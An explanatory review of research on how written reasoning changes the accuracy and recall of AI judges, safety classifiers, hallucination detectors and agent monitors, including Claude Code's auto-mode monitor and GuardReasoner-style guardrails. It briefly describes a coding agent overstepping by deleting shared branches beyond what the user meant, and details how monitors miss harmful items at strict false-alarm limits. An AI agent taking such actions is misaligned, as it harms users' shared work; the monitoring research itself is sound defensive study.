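# When extra reasoning makes AI evaluators and monitors judge worse

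## What AI judges and monitors do, and how their judgments are scored

An AI judge, or evaluator, is a language model that scores, ranks or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. Judges can also mark human work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores one student's solution to a mathematics problem using a reference answer and a marking rubric, and gives partial credit for partly correct steps.

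A monitor is a model or classifier that watches text, or the actions of an AI agent, and flags what looks harmful or wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that many programmers now use daily. Suppose a user tells Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project. The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic made this monitor the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*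 (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%.

### Scoring one answer, comparing two, ranking many

AI judges use three formats, which the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise. A pointwise judge scores a single answer, as in the marking example. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, and a listwise judge ranks a larger set. The choice of format depends on how the verdict will be used. Rubric marking needs an absolute score, while training a model from AI feedback commonly uses preferences between pairs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists such training among the applications of pairwise judging.

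Judgments in one format don't convert reliably into another. An answer that scores 5 on its own can lose a direct comparison with an answer that scored 4, and a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will not reliably prefer A to C. Pairwise judges also tend to favor an answer because of the order in which the two are presented. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, handle this by prompting the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results.

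### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A judge's printed verdict therefore contains less information than these probabilities, which a program can read directly.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, do this for safety classification. They give the model the text to classify, then begin its answer for it, stopping at the exact point where the label belongs. The next token should be "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the score is the share of probability on the second:

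score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Safe) + P(Unsafe))

If the model gives "Unsafe" a probability of 0.686 and "Safe" a probability of 0.294, the score is 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.294) = 0.70. A judge that grades from 1 to 9 likewise assigns a probability to each number. The final grade can be either the most likely value in this score distribution (the mode) or its weighted average (the mean).

So far, this section has described direct judgment, in which the model gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. With a chain of thought, the model first writes out its reasoning, and the program reads the label probabilities at the end. The formula stays the same, but the probabilities now depend on the reasoning text as well as on the item. Write x for the item, r for a chain of thought and v for a verdict. Direct judgment gives P(v | x), and judgment after reasoning gives P(v | x, r) for the one chain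 the model happened to write. A different chain might have led to a different verdict. Capturing that uncertainty would require generating many chains and averaging over them, Σ P(r | x) · P(v | x, r), and even this average need not equal the direct score. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning probably sharpens a judge's score distribution because the initial uncertainty disappears once the model commits to a single line of argument.

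### Switching reasoning on and off

An experimenter can test how reasoning affects a judge by running the same model with and without it. For ordinary models, the simplest way is to use one prompt that asks for an explanation before the label and another that asks only for the label. Models with built-in reasoning need a different method. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models that think by default but also have a non-thinking mode. A user can turn thinking off with a short flag, and the reply then opens with an empty block where the reasoning would have gone. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the inputs for the two modes and confirms that the empty block is the only difference. This makes the comparison about as clean as possible, which explains why Qwen3 appears so often in this literature.

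Chegini and colleagues put the same empty block in front of models that reason by default. This turns off the reasoning, but it may put the model at some disadvantage if its training included few examples of answering without reasoning. Qwen3's training covered both modes. Another method is to limit tokens. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small judges either 10 tokens for a quick verdict or 8,192 for a reasoned one. The comparison had to exclude three of the sixteen judges because they always reason and used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

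Commercial models mostly let users choose a level of reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude almost always thinks at the default effort level and skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest. Some models don't let users turn reasoning off entirely. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* notes that users can disable thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but not on Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* lists "minimal" as the lowest setting for Gemini 3. Experiments on such models can compare less reasoning with more, which is not quite the same as comparing reasoning with none.

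### Thresholds, false alarms and recall

A monitor scores each item and flags those that score at or above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items it flags. High recall alone doesn't show that a monitor is accurate, since one that flags every item has a recall of 100%.

Take ten invented messages, five harmful and five harmless, scored once directly and once after reasoning.

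| Message | Truth | Direct score | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | harmful | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| D | harmless | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| E | harmless | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| F | harmful | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| G | harmless | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| H | harmful | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| I | harmless | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| J | harmless | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With the direct scores and a threshold of 0.50, the monitor correctly flags A, B, C and F but wrongly flags D and E, so recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 also catches H, which raises recall to 100%, but the monitor then wrongly flags G as well, and the false positive rate rises to 60%. A threshold of 0.65 removes every false alarm but misses F and H, so recall is 60%.

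The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms do. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day blocks 100,000 of them at a false positive rate of 10%, and 10,000 at 1%. Chegini and colleagues therefore report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful items a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. Anthropic's coding monitor trades recall for fewer false positives by adding a second check. A fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to err toward blocking, wrongly stops 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower stage with reasoning then re-examines whatever the filter flagged, which reduces false positives to 0.4%. The second stage also lowered recall from about 93% to 83% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

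The last column of the table shows the monitor's scores with reasoning. At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor catches all five harmful messages and wrongly flags only E. Reasoning therefore raises accuracy, the share of all ten verdicts that are right, from 70% to 90%. But if the service can tolerate no false alarms, the threshold must go above 0.98 to clear E, and the monitor then catches only A. Its recall with no false positives is 20%, compared with 60% for the direct scores.

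All the damage here comes from one confident mistake, E. Accuracy counts E as a single error however high its score, but a strict limit on false positives forces the threshold above that score. Pushing every score outward would not change recall at any given false positive rate if the ten messages stayed in the same order. Recall suffers when harmless items land among the very highest scores. Chegini and colleagues trace real losses of this kind to polarization, the movement of scores toward the two extremes, which makes mistakes look as certain as correct verdicts.

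### Three meanings of "worse"

The claim that reasoning makes a judge worse can therefore mean several things, and much apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating those meanings as the same.

In the simplest sense, judging worse means giving more wrong verdicts. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was the most accurate judge that Laddha and colleagues tested on right-or-wrong questions. It agreed with the correct verdict 89.55% of the time when given ten tokens and 87.17% of the time when given room to reason. The gap is small, but each figure is based on 64,824 judgments.

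A judge can also get more verdicts right while its score becomes less informative, as in the table. This happens in grading too. When a judge divides its probability between 7 and 8, its user can see that the answer is a strong 7. Once reasoning has moved nearly all of the probability onto 7, the user can't distinguish that answer from a weak 7. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs a pass or fail, but it matters to someone who has to choose between the two answers.

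The last meaning of "worse" is that reasoning leaves the verdicts about as good as before but uses many more tokens. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on three collections of paired answers and compared the change in accuracy with the ratio of tokens used. Accuracy improved most relative to the extra tokens in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, the judges gained little and sometimes lost accuracy, and in some of the failures the reasoning had brought in considerations irrelevant to the comparison.

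How much extra reasoning raises the total cost of judging depends on the length of the prompt. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of judging N answers as N · (αB_in + βB), where B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β are the prices per token. With a short prompt, reasoning accounts for most of the cost. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), where the judge processes very long videos, the prompt runs to 84,000 tokens and reasoning adds little to the cost. Going from minimal to low effort there raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2% and the cost of the test from $8.26 to $8.79. Going from low to high effort nearly doubled the output and raised accuracy by another half a point.

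### Why reasoning became the default

Chain-of-thought prompting became known for improving results on hard problems with definite answers, and it also leaves an explanation that people can read. Companies then began training models to reason without being prompted. OpenAI, for example, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. An engineer who picks a current model as a judge will therefore often get reasoning without asking for it. The expectation that reasoning helps also contributed to its spread. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, a revised benchmark. Reasoning helped on the new version and hurt on the old one, and the benchmark's makers took this as a sign that the new version was better.

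Zhang and colleagues question whether models' reasoning skill transfers to judging. Open models typically learn to reason on problems with checkable solutions, and their training does not explicitly optimize judging, so the transfer has to be tested.

For their meta-analysis *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by following rules), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count even this small difference in favor of reasoning, because reasoning uses more computation and a fair test would let direct answering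 use the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, had the same result. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Most of the improvement came from working through the steps in writing rather than from having a plan, and a conventional program usually executed the same plan better than the model did.

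Few of these comparisons concerned judging. One dataset for evaluating dialogue showed a large gain from reasoning, and two papers on essay scoring showed none. Laddha and colleagues found that direct verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of 13 judges, while reasoning did better on general tasks for 8 of 13, in one case raising accuracy on a pronoun puzzle from 71% to 95%. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if reasoning helped judges only with mathematics. Direct verdicts probably did well on mathematics because the judges were given the correct answer and only had to match two numbers. The judges that Zhang and colleagues tested had two candidate answers and no key, and reasoning helped them with mathematics. Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on whether the judge has to work something out to reach its verdict, and the subject is only a rough guide to that.

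The meta-analysis also covers models from 2024, most of which reasoned because a prompt told them to. Newer models benefit from reasoning on some tasks where those models did not. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, thinking improved every tested model's results, although the models that used the most extra tokens did not always gain the most. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to judge, step by step, how well agents operate a computer. These judges generally did better with more reasoning effort, although no reasoning sometimes beat a little. When they had to decide whether a subgoal was feasible, more effort generally made the two larger models worse, apparently because they came to overestimate what could be done.

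## Safety and hallucination detectors with reasoning switched on and off

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning on two tasks where avoiding false alarms is important. In safety classification, a detector reads a user's request, or a model's reply to one, and labels it safe or unsafe. A false alarm makes the service refuse a legitimate request. In hallucination detection, the detector reads a question, some documents retrieved by a search, and an answer that a language model wrote from those documents. It must decide whether the documents support everything in the answer. A false alarm makes the system rewrite a correct answer while the user waits.

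Five of the models were ordinary language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, given instructions but no special training. Three others reason by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team also used fine-tuned detectors, which had extra training for the task. For safety, they trained Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 examples, each with a label and a written explanation. For hallucinations, they used Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, two existing detectors that other researchers had built from Llama 3.

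In both modes, the score was the label probability described in the previous section. The safety detectors were tested on nine sets of labeled messages, and the hallucination detectors were tested on six sets of questions and answers.

### Higher accuracy, lower recall

For the fine-tuned safety detector, reasoning raised accuracy and lowered recall at every strict limit on false positives.

| Fine-tuned safety detector | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
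|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 62.6% | 46.0% |

If this detector screened 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a false positive rate of 1% would mean wrongly flagging 999 harmless messages with or without reasoning. At that rate, it would catch 40 of the harmful messages without reasoning and about 14 with it. A reviewer would find one harmful message in every 26 flagged without reasoning, and one in every 72 with it. Catching 40 harmful messages with reasoning would require a false positive rate between 3% and 5%, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 false alarms. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the detector with reasoning would catch 77 harmful messages but raise more than 15,000 false alarms.

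Reasoning also worsened this detector's overall ranking of items. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.884 to 0.855. For the hallucination detector Lynx-8B, reasoning cut recall from 46.5% to 35.4% at a false-alarm limit of 1%, but it raised AUROC and slightly improved recall at a limit of 5%. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms might therefore choose reasoning for Lynx-8B but not for the safety detector.

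Models without special training lost recall too. QwQ-32B's recall on the safety sets averaged 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it, using a prompt that also asked the model to state its confidence. With the ordinary prompt, recall fell further, from 31.7% to 8.1%, although accuracy was almost the same in the two modes. The full results give nineteen averages, one for each model on each task it attempted. Reasoning lowered recall at 1% false positives in all nineteen, by about 1 to 26 points, and raised accuracy in sixteen. The exceptions included untuned Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7%.

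Before fine-tuning, reasoning barely reduced Llama-3-8B's recall on safety, from 31.8% to 29.5%. Fine-tuning raised recall without reasoning to 40.0% and lowered recall with reasoning to 13.8%. The training data may explain this. In every example, the label followed an explanation written to support it, so the model may have learned to treat an explanation's conclusion as certain to be the label. Chegini and colleagues did not test this possibility.

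A 1% limit on false alarms allows only five in a set of 500 harmless items, so a few odd items can move the threshold a long way. This makes the results for single datasets less reliable than the averages. The thresholds also came from the test sets, whereas a working service has to choose its threshold before it sees the messages it will judge.

### How mistakes come to look certain

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety detector's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether its verdicts were right or wrong. Without reasoning, many more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to be among its less confident verdicts.

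To see how the scores reached the extremes, the team stopped the reasoning after each token, prompted the model for its label, and read the probability of "Unsafe". In one example, untuned Llama-3-8B first gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, and this climbed to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The team then averaged the probabilities at each point in the reasoning over all the harmless items that each detector had wrongly flagged. The average rose steadily toward certainty for untuned Llama-3-8B on both tasks, and for Qwen2.5-7B and the fine-tuned detector on safety.

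Part of that rise comes from how the items were selected. The averages include only items that the detector ended up flagging, so their scores had to finish high. These averages don't show that reasoning makes harmless items look more dangerous in general, and another of the team's counts suggests the opposite. Without reasoning, untuned Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new mistakes, leaving 453 false alarms, fewer than half as many. The trouble at strict limits comes from the detector's confidence in those that remain.

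Meeting a strict limit on false positives means keeping only some of the items the detector has already flagged, and the only basis for choosing them is the order of their scores. When nearly all of those scores are close to 1, the order carries little information. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, QwQ-32B caught 81.7% of the harmful replies in BeaverTails, a collection of model replies, and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones. Reducing false positives to 1% means keeping only about one false alarm in seventeen. If the flagged replies were in random order, recall would fall in the same proportion, to 4.7%. Actual recall was 5.0%, compared with 20.8% without reasoning. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, recall with reasoning was 19.3%, which was above the 8.5% expected from random order but far below the 49.7% the model reached without reasoning.

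### Datasets on which reasoning wins

On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model improved by similar amounts. Chegini and colleagues point to QwQ-32B's low false positive rate, which was only 2.4% before the threshold was tightened. The model makes so few confident mistakes that a strict limit has little to remove. Comparing CovidQA with other datasets shows the same pattern.

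| Detector and dataset | False positives at threshold 0.5, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives: without / with reasoning | Recall at 5% false positives: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, CovidQA | 2.4% | 26.6% / 70.6% | 69.8% / 94.4% |
| Lynx-8B, CovidQA | 4.2% | 68.8% / 57.4% | 87.8% / 96.0% |
| QwQ-32B, XSTest | 5.2% | 91.0% / 25.6% | 96.2% / 94.9% |
| QwQ-32B, BeaverTails | 17.3% | 20.8% / 5.0% | 58.2% / 20.8% |
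| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, HarmBench | 44.1% | 21.2% / 0.0% | 52.7% / 0.4% |

Recall with reasoning tends to drop sharply once the false positive limit goes below the detector's ordinary false positive rate. On CovidQA, for example, Lynx-8B has an ordinary rate of 4.2%, and reasoning improves recall at a limit of 5% but reduces it at 1%. An operator can therefore roughly gauge the risk by running the reasoning detector on harmless items at its usual threshold. If it flags 15% of them and the service can tolerate only 1%, reasoning will probably do badly.

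Even when the rate of false alarms is low, reasoning is worth using only if it also improves the verdicts. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on CovidQA by almost ten points. On BeaverTails, it hardly changed the model's accuracy, so nothing offset the loss of ordering among the flagged replies.

### Is the judgment at fault, or only the score?

A defender of reasoning could object that these experiments measure the wrong thing. The model has usually stated its verdict in the explanation before it reaches the label, so the label's probability reflects the model's confidence in what it has just written rather than its confidence about the item. On this view, the judgment may be sound, and the error lies in treating that probability as confidence about the item.

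*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) provides good evidence for the first part of this objection. The open model gpt-oss-120b checked claims against evidence, wrote out its reasoning, and then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or insufficient evidence. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. Xu concludes that the verdict word only copies a decision the model has already made in its reasoning. But Xu also ran the same model on the same claims through another hosting service, always taking the most likely next token. The two services returned different verdicts in 22% of cases, so a probability of 99.998% overstates how reliable the verdict is.

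If reasoning lowers recall only because of how the score is extracted from the model's output, a better extraction method should recover the lost recall. Chegini and colleagues tried one alternative, asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With these stated scores, reasoning raised recall at 1% false positives from 10.0% to 15.5%. This was still slightly below the 16.8% that label probabilities gave after reasoning, and about half the 30.6% they gave without it.

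Stated confidence scores are coarse. If a model gives its highest confidence to more than 1% of the harmless items, the only way to stay within the 1% false-positive limit is to flag nothing, so recall is zero. This happened on four of the nine safety sets with reasoning and on five without it. On the OpenAI Moderation set, though, stated confidence after reasoning reached 29.0% recall, compared with 6.7% for label probabilities after reasoning and 23.2% for label probabilities without reasoning. So after reasoning, stated confidence sometimes captured useful uncertainty that the label probability missed. Averaging over several reasoning chains, as some grading and ranking experiments do, would be a more direct way to look for this uncertainty.

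Still, reasoning made some of the verdicts themselves worse, and the scoring method doesn't explain the decline. The fine-tuned safety detector's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 70.9% on HarmBench and from 95.7% to 84.8% on XSTest. These figures depend only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, so they would be the same if the detector had printed only "Safe" or "Unsafe".

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) found a similar loss in commercial models. The judges, which included Gemini, Claude and GPT models, looked for prompt attacks, which are messages written to make a chatbot break its rules. The test contained 770 harmless messages and 159 attacks. Every model compared scored higher with thinking off on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The scores came from verdicts and confidence levels that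 the judges stated in words, so misleading label probabilities can't explain the difference.

In that comparison, the Gemini and Claude models had a thinking budget of only 1,024 tokens and the GPT models ran at the "low" effort setting, so a larger budget might have given a different result. The judges also still reasoned with thinking off, because the prompt required them to write several intermediate assessments and criticize their own draft verdict. The experiment therefore shows that a little hidden thinking did not help judges that were already reasoning in their written answers, but it did not test them with no reasoning at all.

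The evidence partly supports the objection. Reading the label's probability after a single chain of reasoning discards information about the detector's uncertainty, which probably explains much of the lost recall on datasets where accuracy held steady or rose. But it cannot explain why reasoning produced more wrong verdicts on other datasets.

### Asking for certainty, and averaging the two scores

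The simplest remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was a line in the prompt telling the detector to answer "Unsafe" only if its certainty reached a set threshold, which they varied from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, the 90% threshold raised recall on ToxicChat at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference without reasoning, perhaps because the model couldn't reason about it before answering. Judging without reasoning still did better overall. For anyone who needs the written explanation anyway, the instruction adds very little overhead. The gains suggest that part of the loss from reasoning comes from how readily the model commits to an answer.

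Across the hallucination datasets, an equal-weight average of each detector's scores with reasoning on and off generally matched or beat the better mode on both accuracy and recall. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, the average reached a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, higher than either score alone.

The ten invented messages from the previous section show why averaging the two scores can work. Message E, the harmless one that reasoning flagged, had a reasoned score of 0.98 but a direct score of only 0.55, so its average is 0.765. The harmful messages A, B and C average 0.945, 0.885 and 0.83. A threshold of 0.80 catches all three with no false alarms, which matches the 60% recall of the direct scores. At a threshold of 0.50, the averages give the same verdicts as the reasoned scores and keep their 90% accuracy. The reasoned score largely determines whether an item's average is above 0.50,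 and the direct score improves the ranking of the flagged items.

Averaging takes a little more compute than reasoning alone, since the detector reads every item twice, and it helped little on safety. At 1% false positives, the average had higher recall than the direct score for three of the five ordinary models, by at most about one point. It had lower recall for the other two, by 1.7 points for Llama-3-1B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-32B. If only recall at that limit matters, a safety service would do about as well using the direct score without reasoning.

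## Moderation models trained with and without reasoning

The fine-tuned safety detector in the previous section was trained only on examples that gave an explanation before the label. Switching off its reasoning shows how that model behaves without an explanation, but not how well it would have done if trained to label messages directly. Measuring that requires training two copies of a model on the same examples, one with the explanations and one without. Na (2026) did this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* to test the claims behind GuardReasoner, a family of detectors that write out their reasoning before every verdict.

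### The case for GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued that detectors trained only on labels perform worse, can't explain their verdicts and struggle with new kinds of harm. They collected about 127,000 labeled examples from four safety datasets, gave GPT-4o each example with its correct label, and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to that label. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to write such reasoning followed by a verdict. A further round of training concentrated on examples the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

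Each detector answers three questions about an exchange between a user and a chatbot: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The measure is F1, calculated from recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that catches 80 of 100 harmful messages and raises 40 false alarms has a recall of 80%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 73%. Like accuracy, F1 measures performance at only one threshold.

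The largest GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.09 on the three questions. GPT-4o with a chain of thought averaged 78.62, and Llama Guard 3, a label-only detector built on the same Llama model, averaged 63.25. Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data, though, so its low score can't be attributed to the lack of reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained label-only versions on their own four datasets. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 74.71 when trained on labels only and 81.01 when trained with reasoning.

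Something seems to have gone wrong with the label-only training, which makes the advantage of reasoning less clear than it looks. At the 8-billion size, the label-only version scored 56.57 at recognizing refusals, compared with 89.64 for the reasoning version. But another label-only version, trained on just one of the four datasets, scored 87.65. Models can therefore learn to recognize refusals well without reasoning, and the drop with more data probably comes from a problem with the data or the training. On harmful replies, where the label-only version did not have this drop, reasoning added only 0.28 points.

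### Removing only the reasoning

Na used the same collection, which contains 127,465 examples with both verdicts and reasoning. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. The training was otherwise identical, with a single pass through the data, and Na repeated each run with three random seeds. Na also ran the same comparison on T5-base, an older and smaller language model.

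Na also trained LeanGuard, a detector that doesn't reason. It is built on ModernBERT-large, an encoder model that reads the whole text at once and outputs scores instead of text. It answers all three questions in one pass, using roughly a hundredth of the reasoning detector's computation.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
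| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference for Llama, since the scores with and without it differ by far less than the variation between seeds. T5 scored seven points lower with reasoning, but Na gives this result less weight because T5 always continued from GPT-4o's reasoning during training and had to continue from its own in use, where early mistakes may have led to others. LeanGuard's score shows that a small detector can do well without reasoning, but comparing it with Llama's doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT differs from Llama in both architecture and pretraining.

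The reasoning version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored about the same in both studies, 81.01 in one and 81.35 in the other. But the label-only version scored 74.71 for Liu and colleagues and 81.42 for Na, so most of GuardReasoner's original advantage at this size seems to come from a weak baseline. The finished GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained with three passes through the data and the extra round of training, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.63 points above Na's label-only model, which was trained with one pass.

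Na extends the conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but with weaker evidence. Na compares GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with the encoder rather than with a label-only copy of the same model.

### Wrong training labels and strict limits

People and models both make mistakes when they label training data, so Na deliberately corrupted some of LeanGuard's labels. In the run used for this test, F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted and 80.56 with 30%. A label-only T5 lost almost twice as much. The encoder tolerates bad labels well, but Na did not train a reasoning detector on corrupted labels, so the results don't show whether reasoning detectors tolerate them worse.

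At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning detector caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to polarization, described in the previous section. Some of the gap may come from the difference between an encoder and a model that writes text. But Chegini and colleagues found a similar drop when they switched on reasoning in a single detector, so reasoning probably causes much of the gap.

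### Is the verdict settled before the reasoning?

Na thinks reasoning fails to improve accuracy because it is mostly post-hoc, justifying a verdict the model has already reached. This is plausible because GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each of the training explanations.

To test the idea, Na had the reasoning detector write several chains of thought for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize a harmful verdict from the activations at the moment the detector gave it. Near the start of the reasoning, the probe's average confidence that the verdict would be "harmful" was about 0.67, the same as at the end.

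Neither result is conclusive. Stable verdicts can still depend on the reasoning, just as someone who relies on written steps to work out 17 × 24 should get 408 every time. A flat average from the probe could also hide individual verdicts that moved in opposite directions. Comparing each reasoned verdict with the one the same model gives without reasoning would be more informative. In the previous section, that comparison showed that reasoning cleared most of an untuned Llama-3-8B's false alarms, so reasoning can change verdicts in a model that wasn't specially trained as a detector.

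Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) made this comparison in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* for a related decision, a model's own choice to refuse or answer a request. In four open reasoning models, a probe on the activations at the first token of thinking predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, although the token itself had little predictive value. Once the first 20% of the thinking was fixed, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision.

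Turning thinking on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. The changes didn't make any of the models better overall. Three became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became more likely to refuse both. Ri and colleagues also cite research on ordinary reasoning problems, where early activations predict the final answer much less well for hard questions. The success of an early readout may therefore partly reflect how easy the decision is.

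### Information and computation

There is also a theoretical argument that reasoning can't help. The detector generates its reasoning R from the text X that it is classifying, with some randomness from sampling, so anyone who already has X learns nothing more about the correct label Y from R. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; R | X) = 0.

This is true but proves little, as Na acknowledges, because a model may have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it in one step. Writing 8,633 as 89 × 97 adds no information, but it makes it much easier to see that the number isn't prime. Reasoning could help a detector in the same way.

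Whether reasoning helps a moderation model depends on how difficult the decision is. Na found that a single direction in the trained encoder's activations separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926. If one pass through a network can separate them that well, written reasoning can add little.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, offer some evidence that extra steps still help. They started with a detector trained on GuardReasoner's explanations and gradually replaced the written steps with hidden ones, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself without producing words. With six hidden steps, the 8-billion-parameter detector averaged 83.78 on these tests, against GuardReasoner's 83.77, and ran nearly 13 times faster. With no hidden steps, it scored 80.92. Some of that loss probably comes from removing steps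 the model had learned to rely on, but the result still suggests that extra computation can help a detector even when a written explanation doesn't.

### Images, and replies still being written

In a follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested detectors that handle images as well as text. On harmful replies, ResponseGuard, which has 2 billion parameters and does not reason, scored 77.31, while a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner for images scored 76.56. On harmful requests, the reasoning detector scored higher, at 78.71 against 75.91. This gap was about one point on text requests but four to five points on the two sets that contained images.

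Na suspects that both detectors find images difficult because of perception, since both use a vision component that did not change during training. That would not explain why the reasoning detector does better. Resampling its reasoning changed 7.8% of its verdicts on images and only 2.5% on text, so its verdicts may depend slightly more on reasoning for images. The two detectors also differ in their base models and training objectives, and Na does not present the study as a controlled test of reasoning.

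The practical difference is speed. ResponseGuard reaches a verdict in 68 milliseconds, while the reasoning detector takes about 10 seconds. A service could therefore run ResponseGuard after every sentence as a chatbot writes its reply. In Na's test, this stopped 95% of harmful replies before they were finished, typically 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which most services would find unacceptable, so a usable version would need a higher threshold and would stop fewer harmful replies.

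### Unfamiliar rules and larger models

Na leaves open two explanations for the main result. Moderation may not need reasoning, or standard benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference. Experiments with unfamiliar rules favor the second explanation.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, had already compared training with and without reasoning on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on standard benchmarks and on custom policies that were not in its training data. Such a policy might ban tax advice or allow slurs in a game. The table gives the scores on the same 0–100 scale as before.

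| Llama-3.1-8B detector | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Trained on full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Trained on one-sentence reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

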